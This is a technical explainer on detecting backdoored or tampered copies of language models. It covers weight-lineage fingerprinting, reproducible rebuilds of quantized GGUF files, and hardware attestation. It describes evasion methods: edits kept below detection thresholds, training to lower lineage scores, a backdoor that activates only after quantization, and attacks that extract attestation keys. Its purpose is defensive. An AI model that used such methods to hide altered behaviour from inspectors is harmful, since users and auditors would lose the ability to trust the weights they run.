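Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, makes this test cheap enough to run on a laptop:

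1. It reads the file's header.
2. For each large matrix, it picks 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The positions depend only on a fixed seed and on the matrix's role, layer and size.
3. It downloads only the parts of the file it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights, this means 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes.
4. It computes four kinds of signal and compares them with stored values for 37 well-known base models.
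5. It combines the signals into a probability for each candidate parent, and reports a match only at 0.90 or above.

Because the positions are fixed, the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. The cosine between the samples is therefore a good estimate of the cosine between the full matrices.

| Signal | What the tool compares | What the signal survives |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How widely the weights vary in each layer | Fine-tuning and further pretraining |
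| Short vectors | Biases and the scaling factors between layers | Heavy further training |
| Sampled weights | The cosine between the two samples | Fine-tuning |
| Singular values | The sizes of each matrix's main components | Reordering of the neurons |

If the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool abstains and labels the evidence suggestive. If it can't compute a signal, it fills in that signal's average for unrelated models, so that a missing signal doesn't count as evidence for a match.

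It also prints the scores of unrelated models next to each result, because a score is hard to interpret without them. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the spread curves of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

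Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 public models whose publishers had documented the parent model, with eight candidate parents for each. They expected the tool to abstain on two of the models, one with extra layers and one in a 4-bit format it can't unpack, so they set those aside in advance. The tool found the true parent of each of the other 13. It made no false matches among 107 hard negatives, which were pairs of models from different families. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

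This is a very small test, as Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge. Even if every pair were independent, a tool that misses about a fifth of true parents could still get 13 out of 13 right, and one with a false match rate of almost 3% could still make no errors in 107 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since the same few models appear in many of them. The negative pairs also didn't include wrong parents from the right family, such as Mistral 7B v0.3 for a model that came from v0.1, which are the mistakes most likely to spoil a subtraction unnoticed.

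The tool can also read 4-bit GGUF files. It unpacks the sampled blocks and reverses the reordering that the usual converter applies to some attention weights in Llama-type models. Rounding to 4 bits changes the cosine about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool labels a plain 4-bit copy as a fine-tune and adds a note that it may be only a quantized copy. This label doesn't affect which parent the tool names.

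### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model has several parents, so subtracting one parent leaves traces of the others. Most merges are close to a weighted sum of their parents, and nearly the same sum holds at every sampled position, so modelDNA can work out the mixing weights from the samples alone.

Suppose the tool samples two positions. Parent A has the values (1.00, 2.00), parent B has (1.10, 1.80) and the merge has (1.05, 1.92). If the two mixing weights add up to one, the merge is roughly $A + t(B - A)$, where $t$ is parent B's share. The difference $B - A$ is (0.10, −0.20), and the merge minus A is (0.05, −0.08). The least-squares estimate is

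$$t = \frac{0.05 \times 0.10 + (-0.08) \times (-0.20)}{0.10^2 + (-0.20)^2} = \frac{0.021}{0.05} = 0.42$$

The mixture is therefore about 58% A and 42% B. It predicts (1.042, 1.916) and leaves an error about a tenth as large as parent A alone does.

When identifying the parents of a merge, it is essential to compare their differences from the base model. The parents usually come from the same base, and their weights have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so they are very hard to tell apart by fitting the weights directly. Their differences from the base are easy to tell apart because different training runs change the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

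Adding a second parent always improves the fit, even for a model that isn't a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir found that an ordinary fine-tune can show an improvement of about 25% over the best single parent, so the tool calls a model a merge only if the improvement is at least 30%. For NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the improvement was 78%. Its mixing weights varied from layer to layer, and for the attention matrices, the recovered mixing weights had a correlation of 0.999 with those in the published recipe.

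For Monarch-7B, the tool recovered merge weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, against published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It still classified the result as ambiguous, because two of the three parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise by randomly dropping some of each parent's changes.

The tool's answer also depends on which candidates the user lists. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, the tool gave Monarch-7B all the weight when it was on the list. When the list included only the earlier generation, the tool gave one grandparent a weight of 0.44, which could be mistaken for part of the model's recipe.

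An inspector who has the correct merge recipe can subtract the weighted sum of the parent models from the copy, instead of subtracting a single base model. The inspector also needs to check each parent, since the merged model may have inherited part of a hidden rule from it.

### Copies with rearranged weights

A publisher can disguise a copy's origin without changing what the model does. A feed-forward block sums the contributions of its key-value pairs, and order doesn't affect a sum, so the publisher can shuffle the pairs. If the block uses ReLU, the publisher can also double every number in a key and halve every number in its value. Either change makes a position-by-position comparison with the base model's weights fail.

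Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a score that these changes cannot affect. In the simple design without gates, they multiply the block's two matrices together, which gives

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Shuffling the pairs only reorders this sum, and the doubling and halving cancel. Training gives every model of this kind a similar component along the identity matrix (the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

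$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the width of the model. For example, a matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1) has a diagonal sum of −4 and a width of 2. Subtracting −4/2 = −2 times the identity leaves rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which form the centred residual signature. The lineage score is the average cosine between the signatures of matching layers.

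Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and the fine-tune Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. Seven models with the same architecture but separate training all scored below 0.001. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons of four chat models, their own score changed by less than one part in ten million, while the ordinary cosine fell by more than 93%.

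The score can only compare two models of the same depth and width. It is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model is the parent or whether both came from a third. An attacker can also train a model to lower the score. In a small test network, lowering it to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

Someone selling a stolen model might accept that drawback, but the publisher of a backdoored copy usually has no reason to, because the copy is more convincing if it matches its declared base. If a copy scores high on signatures but low on plain cosine similarity, an inspector should ask why someone rearranged its neurons, and has to put them back in order before subtracting anything.

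### Parent, grandparent or imitation

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to separate a direct parent from an earlier ancestor. Their "attestation" is a test, not a signed statement. It starts by building a third model from three sets of weights:

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model from which the parent's training started, $\theta_P$ is the parent and $\theta_C$ is the suspected child. This third model is meant to capture what the child lost or changed. Shang and colleagues put 300 questions to all three models, five times each, and converted the answers into vectors. A small trained network then combines the vectors of the child and the third model. If the result is close to the parent's vector, the test accepts the claimed relationship.

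In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the test detected 97% of true descendants and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated models. For image classifiers, direct parents typically scored between 0.83 and 0.88 and grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57. But the test needs known parent-child pairs for training, as well as the starting weights, so it takes much more preparation than modelDNA.

If a copy is available only through a hosted service, these weight comparisons are impossible. Ogawa and colleagues instead use the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants inherit the increase. Their method picked the right parent 74% of the time in small family trees, where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time or less. It used the actual training examples, which an outside inspector would rarely have, and it doesn't handle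 merges.

Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another model's answers, leaves no trace of the original model in the new model's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models scored about 0.002 against the models they imitated, no higher than unrelated models. Shang and colleagues could still detect some distilled image classifiers by their behaviour, but the detection rate fell from 76% to 36% as the imitations got worse. In any case, a distilled copy has no base model for an inspector to subtract.

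### The parent of the example copy

If the example copy's publisher names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, an inspector who ran modelDNA would probably get a match with the Llama 3.1 family and the label "fine-tune". At 4 bits, that result would be expected with or without an added rule.

The inspector could choose between the pretrained model and Instruct by reusing the merge calculation with these two as the candidate parents. A copy of Instruct should get a merge weight close to 1 on Instruct and close to 0 on the pretrained model. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test this use, but rounding errors should largely cancel over half a million sampled weights per matrix. A merge weight well between 0 and 1, or an unusually large remainder, would suggest that the copy came from someone else's fine-tune. Once the inspector has settled on a parent, they would use its exact release, identified by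 hash, to rebuild the copy and analyse the weight difference.

Even a perfect match is almost no evidence of whether someone added a small edit. If an editor completely replaced one of the 14,336 columns in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, the cosine between the full matrices would fall by about 0.00007, while 4-bit rounding alone lowers it by about 0.002. Only about 37 of the 524,288 weights that modelDNA samples from that matrix would lie in the altered column. A backdoored version of the example copy would therefore match Instruct just as well as one without the backdoor.

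## Rebuilding a copy from its declared inputs

A rebuild can catch edits far too small to affect a similarity score. The inspector starts from the same weights as the publisher, repeats the declared steps and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published copy. The hashes differ if even one weight differs. Software developers have checked software this way for more than a decade.

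### Reproducible builds

Most people install programs that somebody else compiled, or translated from readable source code into processor instructions. They can't see whether the compiled program came from the published source. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. The environment includes the compiler, the libraries and any settings that affect the output.

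Builds often differ for mundane reasons, even when nobody has tampered with them. The most common are timestamps and the names of the build folders, according to Levsen (2026) in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*. Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* describes two remedies: developers can keep a detail from affecting the output, or record it so that others can copy it. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, records each package's build environment in a small text file.

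A rebuilding service reads these files, sets up the same tools, compiles each package again and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages in the PC version of Debian's next release matched, as did 95.6% of those in the current release. That month Debian began blocking new packages that don't match and existing ones that have stopped matching, as Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team*.

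A single rebuilder could lie, or an attacker could break into its machine. Five or six rebuilding services cover Debian, and Levsen has asked for more people to set them up. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that once several independent parties agree on the correct result, any copy that differs becomes suspect.

### A compiler that hid its own backdoor

Rebuilders who all use the same tools can all get the same wrong result. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how this can happen with a C compiler. Thompson altered the compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. Thompson could then delete both from the source, and anyone who compiled the clean source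 with the altered compiler would still get a compiler with the backdoor.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a defence. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was compiled from its own source by an earlier copy of itself, the inspector does the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler.
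2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The first result will look different from the suspect compiler because different compilers translate the same program differently. But it should behave as the source code specifies, so it should produce the same output as a clean copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains rules missing from its source, the files in the last step will differ, unless the second compiler inserts the same rules.

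Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one with a deliberate backdoor. He points out on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the inspector can choose the second compiler after the attack, so the attacker can't know in advance which one to corrupt. A match shows that the source code describes the compiler accurately, but someone still has to read the source code.

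Quantizers, the programs that compress models, could have the same problem. A corrupted quantizer could add a hidden rule to every copy of a popular model, and anyone who rebuilt a copy with that quantizer would get the same file and confirm the result. The defence is simpler here because a quantizer doesn't compile itself. An inspector can compile it from source with two unrelated compilers, ideally on two kinds of processor, and check that both versions produce the same compressed file.

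### What determines a 4-bit file

Liu and Tsai write the making of a compressed file as

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

where $T$ is the quantizer and $Q$ is the file it produces. $W$ is the 16-bit weights, and $\theta$ is the recipe, which gives the number format for each matrix. $C$ is the calibration file, with statistics on which weights matter most. $M$ is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and the chat template. $E$ is the environment: the quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, and the processor.

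Two honest people can quantize the same signed weights and get different 4-bit files, and a user can't use the developer's signature to choose between them.

None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in Liu and Tsai's August 2026 survey recorded enough for a rebuild, mainly because the build environment was missing. The weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of them, but only 19 model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the software that made the GGUF files.

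Liu and Tsai then tried anyway to rebuild eight files from bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. The files were 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four Qwen models. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one, an 8-bit file. After they supplied two missing settings, seven files matched bit for bit on x86, the type of processor in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

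One setting missing from the cards was the recipe, which specifies the format of every matrix. The cards named a standard preset, Q4_K_M, but for three of the models the publisher had departed from it, for example by keeping some matrices at higher precision. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 available compressed versions. They could rebuild every one with the recipe, but none from the preset's name alone. An inspector can read the recipe from the compressed file's header.

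The other missing setting was floating-point contraction, which lets a processor do a multiplication and an addition in one step and round only once. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. The machine gets 0.0100 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.00880 if it rounds only at the end.

Such differences matter because the quantizer tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly equal errors, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the quantizer keeps, and then many of the 4-bit codes in the block change.

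Liu and Tsai compressed one model into four formats on a Mac and on a Linux PC. Three of the four files differed between the machines with default settings, but all four were identical with contraction switched off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is within the measurement error. The two machines used different compilers, so their agreement is some evidence that neither compiler had tampered with the quantizer. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not switch contraction off by default.

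Most of the remaining failures had harmless explanations. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files differed in a single matrix, where the two processors stored different codes for the same zeros. The file that failed on both processors was a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, made with an older version of llama.cpp whose output also depends on which instructions the processor supports. Liu and Tsai tried six setups, and the best one reproduced 170 of the file's 339 matrices.

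### Why a near match is not enough

An inspector who doesn't know the build environment might accept a copy that nearly matches the rebuild. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this would let through. They counted the weights in a 4-bit model that differed from a reference build by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights in their matrix. In honest builds from different environments, between 0.018% and 0.19% of weights differed by that much.

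The inspector has to tolerate the top of that range, so an attacker could shift up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step each, undetected. In Liu and Tsai's 1.5-billion-weight model, that is about two million weights, or 15 times as many as Astra's repair changed. But each change has to be small, because Liu and Tsai also tested for the largest single change in the model, and this test exposed even one weight that they had moved as far as its 4-bit code allowed.

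These figures are for edits at random positions, and an attacker who picks the positions can do much more with fewer edits. Liu and Tsai changed only a single token's entries in the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores, keeping each change below the threshold. None of their statistical tests detected the edits, but the model now completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

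An exact comparison would catch all of these edits. A match is convincing even if the inspector found the right environment by trial and error, because hashes don't match by chance. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering. For one Qwen model, four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none of which matched the publisher's. When the files differ, the inspector can still compare them matrix by matrix and rule out tampering during compression in every matrix that matches.

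### Checking a random sample

An inspector could also recompute only part of the file. The usual 4-bit GGUF formats store weights in blocks of 256, and the inspector can recompute each block separately. If an attacker altered $m$ of the $N$ blocks and the inspector checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

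where the approximation holds if $k$ is a small part of $N$. If the attacker altered 0.1% of the blocks, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, so they find the tampering 95% of the time. But if the attacker altered a single block, the chance of finding it is just $k/N$, and the inspector has to check 95% of the file.

The example copy has about 31 million blocks. Rewriting one feed-forward neuron would alter 4,128 of them, assuming every change survives rounding. The neuron's key and gate are rows of 4,096 consecutive weights, so they fill 16 blocks each, while its value is a column that crosses 4,096 different blocks. Checking about 23,000 random blocks would give an inspector a 95% chance of finding the edit. If the editor changed only the key and the gate, the inspector would need to check about 2.8 million blocks,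 or 9% of the file, for the same chance.

Sampling saves less work than these numbers suggest, because the inspector normally has to download and hash the developer's whole release to confirm that the original weights for each block are genuine. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend a full rebuild wherever one is possible.

### Merges, adapters and steering edits

Liu and Tsai tested conversion and compression, but not the edits a publisher might make between the two. How well rebuilding works for those edits has to be inferred from the arithmetic, because it has not been measured.

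Merges should be fairly easy to rebuild, because each weight in a typical merge depends on only one weight from each parent. The publisher has to declare the parents' hashes, the mixing coefficients for every layer, the precision of the arithmetic and the order of the additions. If the merging method has a random step, the publisher also has to declare the random seed and the version of the software that used it.

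Merging a LoRA adapter into the main weights is less predictable. In a rank-16 adapter, the change to each weight is the sum of 16 products, and different machines may add them in a different order. Suppose this makes their results differ by one part in $2^{24}$, which is typical of 32-bit arithmetic, and each weight is then rounded to about one part in $2^8$ when the file is saved. Roughly one weight in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, could be rounded differently. That would be about 900 weights in one large feed-forward matrix of the example copy, and a single different weight is enough to change the hash. An exact match may therefore require the same software and type of processor.

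A steering edit computed by a fixed formula can have the same problem, because removing a direction from a matrix requires dot products, which are sums of thousands of terms. The publisher can avoid this by supplying the direction and a multiplier for each column, as one could for Astra's repair. The rebuild then needs only one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, so two machines should agree if they use the same precision and contraction setting. Supplying the edited weights is safer still, since nobody has to recompute them.

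The hardest thing to reproduce is a vector that the publisher extracted from activations. Like such a vector, a calibration file comes from running the model on text. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute a calibration file from the same text with the same version of llama.cpp, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly on either type of processor. The typical difference was 0.0055%, but compressing the model with the recomputed file instead of the original changed 141 of the model's 335 matrices.

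A steering vector would probably vary between machines too, perhaps by more, because subtracting two similar averages magnifies small errors. The publisher should therefore release the vector itself, so that an exact rebuild doesn't depend on recomputing it.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by running models on whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so different machines could compute identical activations. For a small Qwen model, the converted file is about 25% larger than the original.

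| Step | What the publisher has to pin | Can others expect an exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a 16-bit GGUF file | Hash of the developer's release, version of the converter | Yes, in the one case Liu and Tsai tested |
| Merge | Parents' hashes, mixing weights, precision, order of additions, any random seed | Probably |
| Merging in an adapter | Hashes of the base and adapter, scaling factor, precision, software, type of processor | Only on a similar machine |
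| Steering edit, from the new numbers | The numbers and their positions | Yes |
| Steering edit, from a direction and multipliers | Both of these, precision, contraction setting | Probably |
| Steering vector, from prompts | Model, prompts and their order, layer, token positions, batch size, precision, software, exact processor or graphics card | No, only a close one |
| Compression to 4 bits | Recipe, calibration file, quantizer version, compiler settings, type of processor | Usually, with recent versions of llama.cpp |

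Debian can be far less strict about hardware. Its *Reproducible builds* lists the processor model and number of cores among the things that may differ between the original build and a rebuild. Models in some other 4-bit formats are made on graphics cards, and Liu and Tsai suspect that exact rebuilds of these may be impossible. If so, users would have to rely on attestation by secure hardware.

### What a matching rebuild can miss

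A rebuild repeats anything bad in its inputs. If the publisher's 16-bit file already contains a hidden rule, a compressed copy made from that file will still match the rebuild. The XZ backdoor would also have survived a rebuild, because it was in the release archive that everyone built from. An inspector therefore has to start from the developer's own release and repeat the conversion as well as the compression.

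*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that trains a model to behave normally at full 16-bit precision but badly after compression to GGUF. The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF formats, and in one test it raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Someone who tested the 16-bit model would see nothing wrong, and a rebuild of the compressed file would match perfectly. If the 16-bit weights are the developer's own, only the developer could have prepared them this way.

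The publisher could also tamper with the calibration file. This file can only influence how the quantizer rounds the weights, which limits the damage, but Liu and Tsai mention an earlier attack that plants a backdoor solely by controlling which way weights are rounded. An inspector can recompute the file's statistics from the declared text and reject the file if they differ by much more than the usual tiny amount. The publisher could still have chosen the text to favour certain roundings.

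Matching weights also don't show that the chat template is unchanged. Liu and Tsai compared only the matrices because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the header, which would change the hash of the whole file. The inspector has to compare the rest of the header separately, or a hidden instruction like timdedid's could go unnoticed.

### Rebuilding the example copy

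Suppose the example copy's publisher names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base and releases the 61,440 new numbers, the calibration file and a description of the build environment. The inspector would then do the following:

1. Download Meta's release and check its hash.
2. Convert it to a 16-bit GGUF file with the declared version of the converter.
3. Insert the new numbers and compare the result with the declared hash of the edited model.
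4. Compile the declared version of llama.cpp with the declared settings.
5. Compress the edited model, using the calibration file and the recipe in the copy's header.
6. Compare every matrix with the copy's, then read through any differences in the header.

If every part of the rebuilt copy matches the published one, the publisher made no changes to the weights beyond those declared, before or after compression. The 61,440 declared numbers could still contain a hidden rule, and the calibration file still needs a separate check.

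If some matrices don't match, the pattern may help explain why. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the wrong contraction setting changed 142 of the 335 matrices in a small Qwen model, so widespread differences suggest that the rebuild ran in the wrong environment. If only one layer's feed-forward block differs, the inspector should first check whether the stored codes stand for the same numbers, as they did in the blocks of zeros. If they don't, the copy probably contains an edit the publisher didn't declare.

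Most publishers don't release an update file, but a partial rebuild may still be useful. llama.cpp compresses each matrix separately, so the inspector can compress the unedited base model and see which matrices match the copy's. If the rule is in layers 14 to 18, as in the illustrative declaration, all but 15 of the roughly 290 matrices should match, provided the inspector has the calibration file and finds the right environment. The inspector can then concentrate on those 15.

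Anyone who can do all this could make their own 4-bit copy from Meta's release and the new numbers instead of running the publisher's file. The rebuild is more useful to people who can't do it themselves, since one person's result applies to every download with the same hash. Liu and Tsai propose that publishers sign a list of all the inputs and that independent rebuilders record their results in a public log. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and confirms that different machines produce the same file. Developers can also reduce the need for third-party copies. IBM, for example, makes GGUF versions of its own Granite models through an automated process that it describes in its public *gguf* repository.

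## Attesting training, editing and serving that cannot be rebuilt

Rerunning training or re-extracting a steering vector from prompts rarely reproduces the original result exactly, and repeating a fine-tuning run also costs as much as the original. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they have nothing to rebuild or compare.

An inspector who cannot rebuild a job needs evidence from when it ran. A dishonest publisher could sign a false description of the job, so most proposals have a processor sign the description instead.

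### How secure hardware signs for a job

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can shield a whole virtual machine, and some NVIDIA GPUs can join it over an encrypted link. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used an Intel processor and an H100 GPU to attest work on language models. Their system goes through these steps:

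1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's image, which contains the operating system and all the programs, and starts it.
2. Someone requests a job and supplies a random number.
3. The program inside reads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them and runs the job.
4. It hashes the outputs and collects a signed report from the GPU about its firmware and settings.
5. Intel's signing software signs the hashes of the image, inputs and outputs, together with the random number. The machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read the key.
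6. The inspector checks the signature against Intel's certificate and compares each hash with the expected value. The random number shows that the statement is not an old one.

The inspector has to know which image hash to expect. Otherwise, a publisher could use a genuine secure machine to run a program that reports false results. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a system for attesting software builds, deals with this by making the image reproducible from public source code. Someone still has to rebuild that small, fixed program, but not every job.

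Code from a model's repository could also tamper with the hashing program if both ran side by side. Arko and Asad describe an earlier design that runs such code in a separate sandbox, and they plan to add this sandboxing to their own system.

### Producing an edit

For fine-tuning or compression, Chantasantitam and colleagues' signed statement covers the starting model, its tokenizer, the settings, any training data or adapter, and the finished model. Large datasets stay on disk, where the machine's owner could swap records after the program had hashed them. The program therefore hashes each record when it reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the program multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order:

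$$H = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is record number $i$, the function $h$ turns the record and its number into one large number, and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. Including the record's number makes it possible to detect an owner who supplies record 7 when the program requests record 3.

The measurements add little time to long jobs. On the same secure machine, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA took 268.8 minutes with the measurements and 268.3 minutes without them. Compressing the model took 813 seconds instead of 774.

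Chantasantitam and colleagues' system accepts scripts for new kinds of jobs, though they did not use it to attest a steering edit. If the example copy's publisher wanted to keep the contrasting prompts secret, a public program in a secure machine could extract the vectors from those prompts, write the rule into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compress the result. The resulting attestation would link Meta's release, the secret prompts and the program to the finished copy.

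Anyone could then read the program and confirm that it makes one edit by a fixed formula. A publisher who supplies only the new weights can choose 61,440 numbers freely, which leaves much more room for a second behaviour. The prompts still determine the direction and the condition, so someone other than the publisher should read them.

### Running an evaluation

A publisher who reports test results can choose which model to test and which results to report. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a developer who won't reveal the weights and an auditor who won't reveal the questions. Both send encrypted files to a secure machine, which runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The signed statement goes into a public log. When a service later loads the model, another secure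 machine starts only if the model's hash matches the audited one.

The paper's prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, much like the example copy, on Amazon's secure machines. These had no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the secure machine, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. At these prices, the secure machine cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

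Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the MMLU benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with an H100, which took 8.8 minutes with attestation and 7.8 without. The difference was about 12 seconds when the questions fit into protected memory.

### Serving a model

A hosted service can load exactly the declared weights and still steer the model while it runs, so a signed statement about the weights alone is not enough. The statement has to cover everything that can change an answer:

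| Part of the service | What the operator could do if the statement didn't cover it |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and chat template | Serve a different or altered model |
| Program code | Test for a condition and shift the activations when it holds |
| Steering files, with their layers and strengths | Load a second vector, or use the declared one at another strength |
| Adapters | Add a rule on top of the genuine weights |
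| System prompt | Instruct the model to act differently when a phrase appears |
| The user's prompt and the answer | Present a genuine statement with an answer from another machine |

Recent designs cover most of this list. *KNOX* (2026) describes a statement that links the weights, the prompt with its context, the answer and the GPU's own report. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the statement also covers an adapter and the system prompt. Neither statement has a separate entry for steering files. The image hash covers a steering file built into the machine's image, but if the program loads one later, it has to hash the file and add the result to the statement.

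Users can recompute the hashes of their own prompt and the answer, but not of a secret system prompt, so an auditor who has read that prompt would have to publish its expected hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, users also encrypt their prompts with a key created by the secure machine, which prevents the operator from quietly sending them to another model.

Signing every answer separately can be slow. For a single question to Llama 3.1 8B, Chantasantitam and colleagues measured 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without, so attestation roughly tripled the wait. They report an overhead of 66% because they divided the extra time by the total with attestation. Hashing the weights took nearly all the extra time. Over a session of 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. *KNOX* and the *Trusted Model Environment* hash the weights once and reuse the result.

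Running GPUs in secure mode slows serving. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with secure mode on and off. The GPU calculates equally fast in both modes, but in secure mode each command to it takes about 12 microseconds longer, and traffic between GPUs has to be encrypted and decrypted. Well-configured services lost 1% to 3% of their speed, while standard serving software lost 30% to 40%. The largest model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, lost 2% to 11%, with the smallest loss on long prompts.

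Asad and Grunseid's employer sells confidential computing, and they did not measure how long attestation or startup takes. Secure mode will slow a service more if it keeps swapping models in and out of memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 swapping models this way handled 45% to 70% more work with secure mode off.

The evidence is also incomplete for models that need several GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can verify that each GPU is in secure mode, but not which program manages the connections between the GPUs or how it has set them up.

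### Attacks on the hardware

All these statements depend on keys inside the processor, and researchers have extracted such keys. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a probe for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers could therefore recognise which table entries the processor read while signing, and they worked out Intel's attestation key from the pattern.

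Chuang and colleagues used the key from a fully updated machine to sign false statements that passed verification. They also presented another computer's GPU report as their own, making work on an unprotected GPU appear secure.

Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. New software can't fix the problem, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic. Intel used to make a version of the technology with stronger encryption but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

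In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their signing keys. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign as a new one. But anyone with the original secret can compute all the keys, so a report from a Milan processor that names the latest firmware is no more trustworthy than one that names an older version. The attack requires full control of the host machine, which secure hardware is meant to withstand.

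Weights can also change after the program has hashed them. *GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated an attack that flips bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory and can alter models stored there, although it showed the whole attack on only one GPU.

The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. If the example copy's publisher owns the secure server, the server's statement is only slightly better than the publisher's own signature. A statement from a server in a large cloud company's data centre is stronger, because the publisher would need an insider's help to falsify it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify the hardware's location or to accept only listed processors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on several makers' hardware, so that the inspector can choose which maker to trust.

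### Training logs that a checker replays

A provider without secure GPUs can train on ordinary ones if it keeps a detailed log. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a training run into blocks, for example four layers over eight steps. The provider saves the activations, gradients and weights at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and a secure processor recomputes them from the saved values. The processor holds only one block at a time, so it needs neither a GPU nor enough memory for the whole model.

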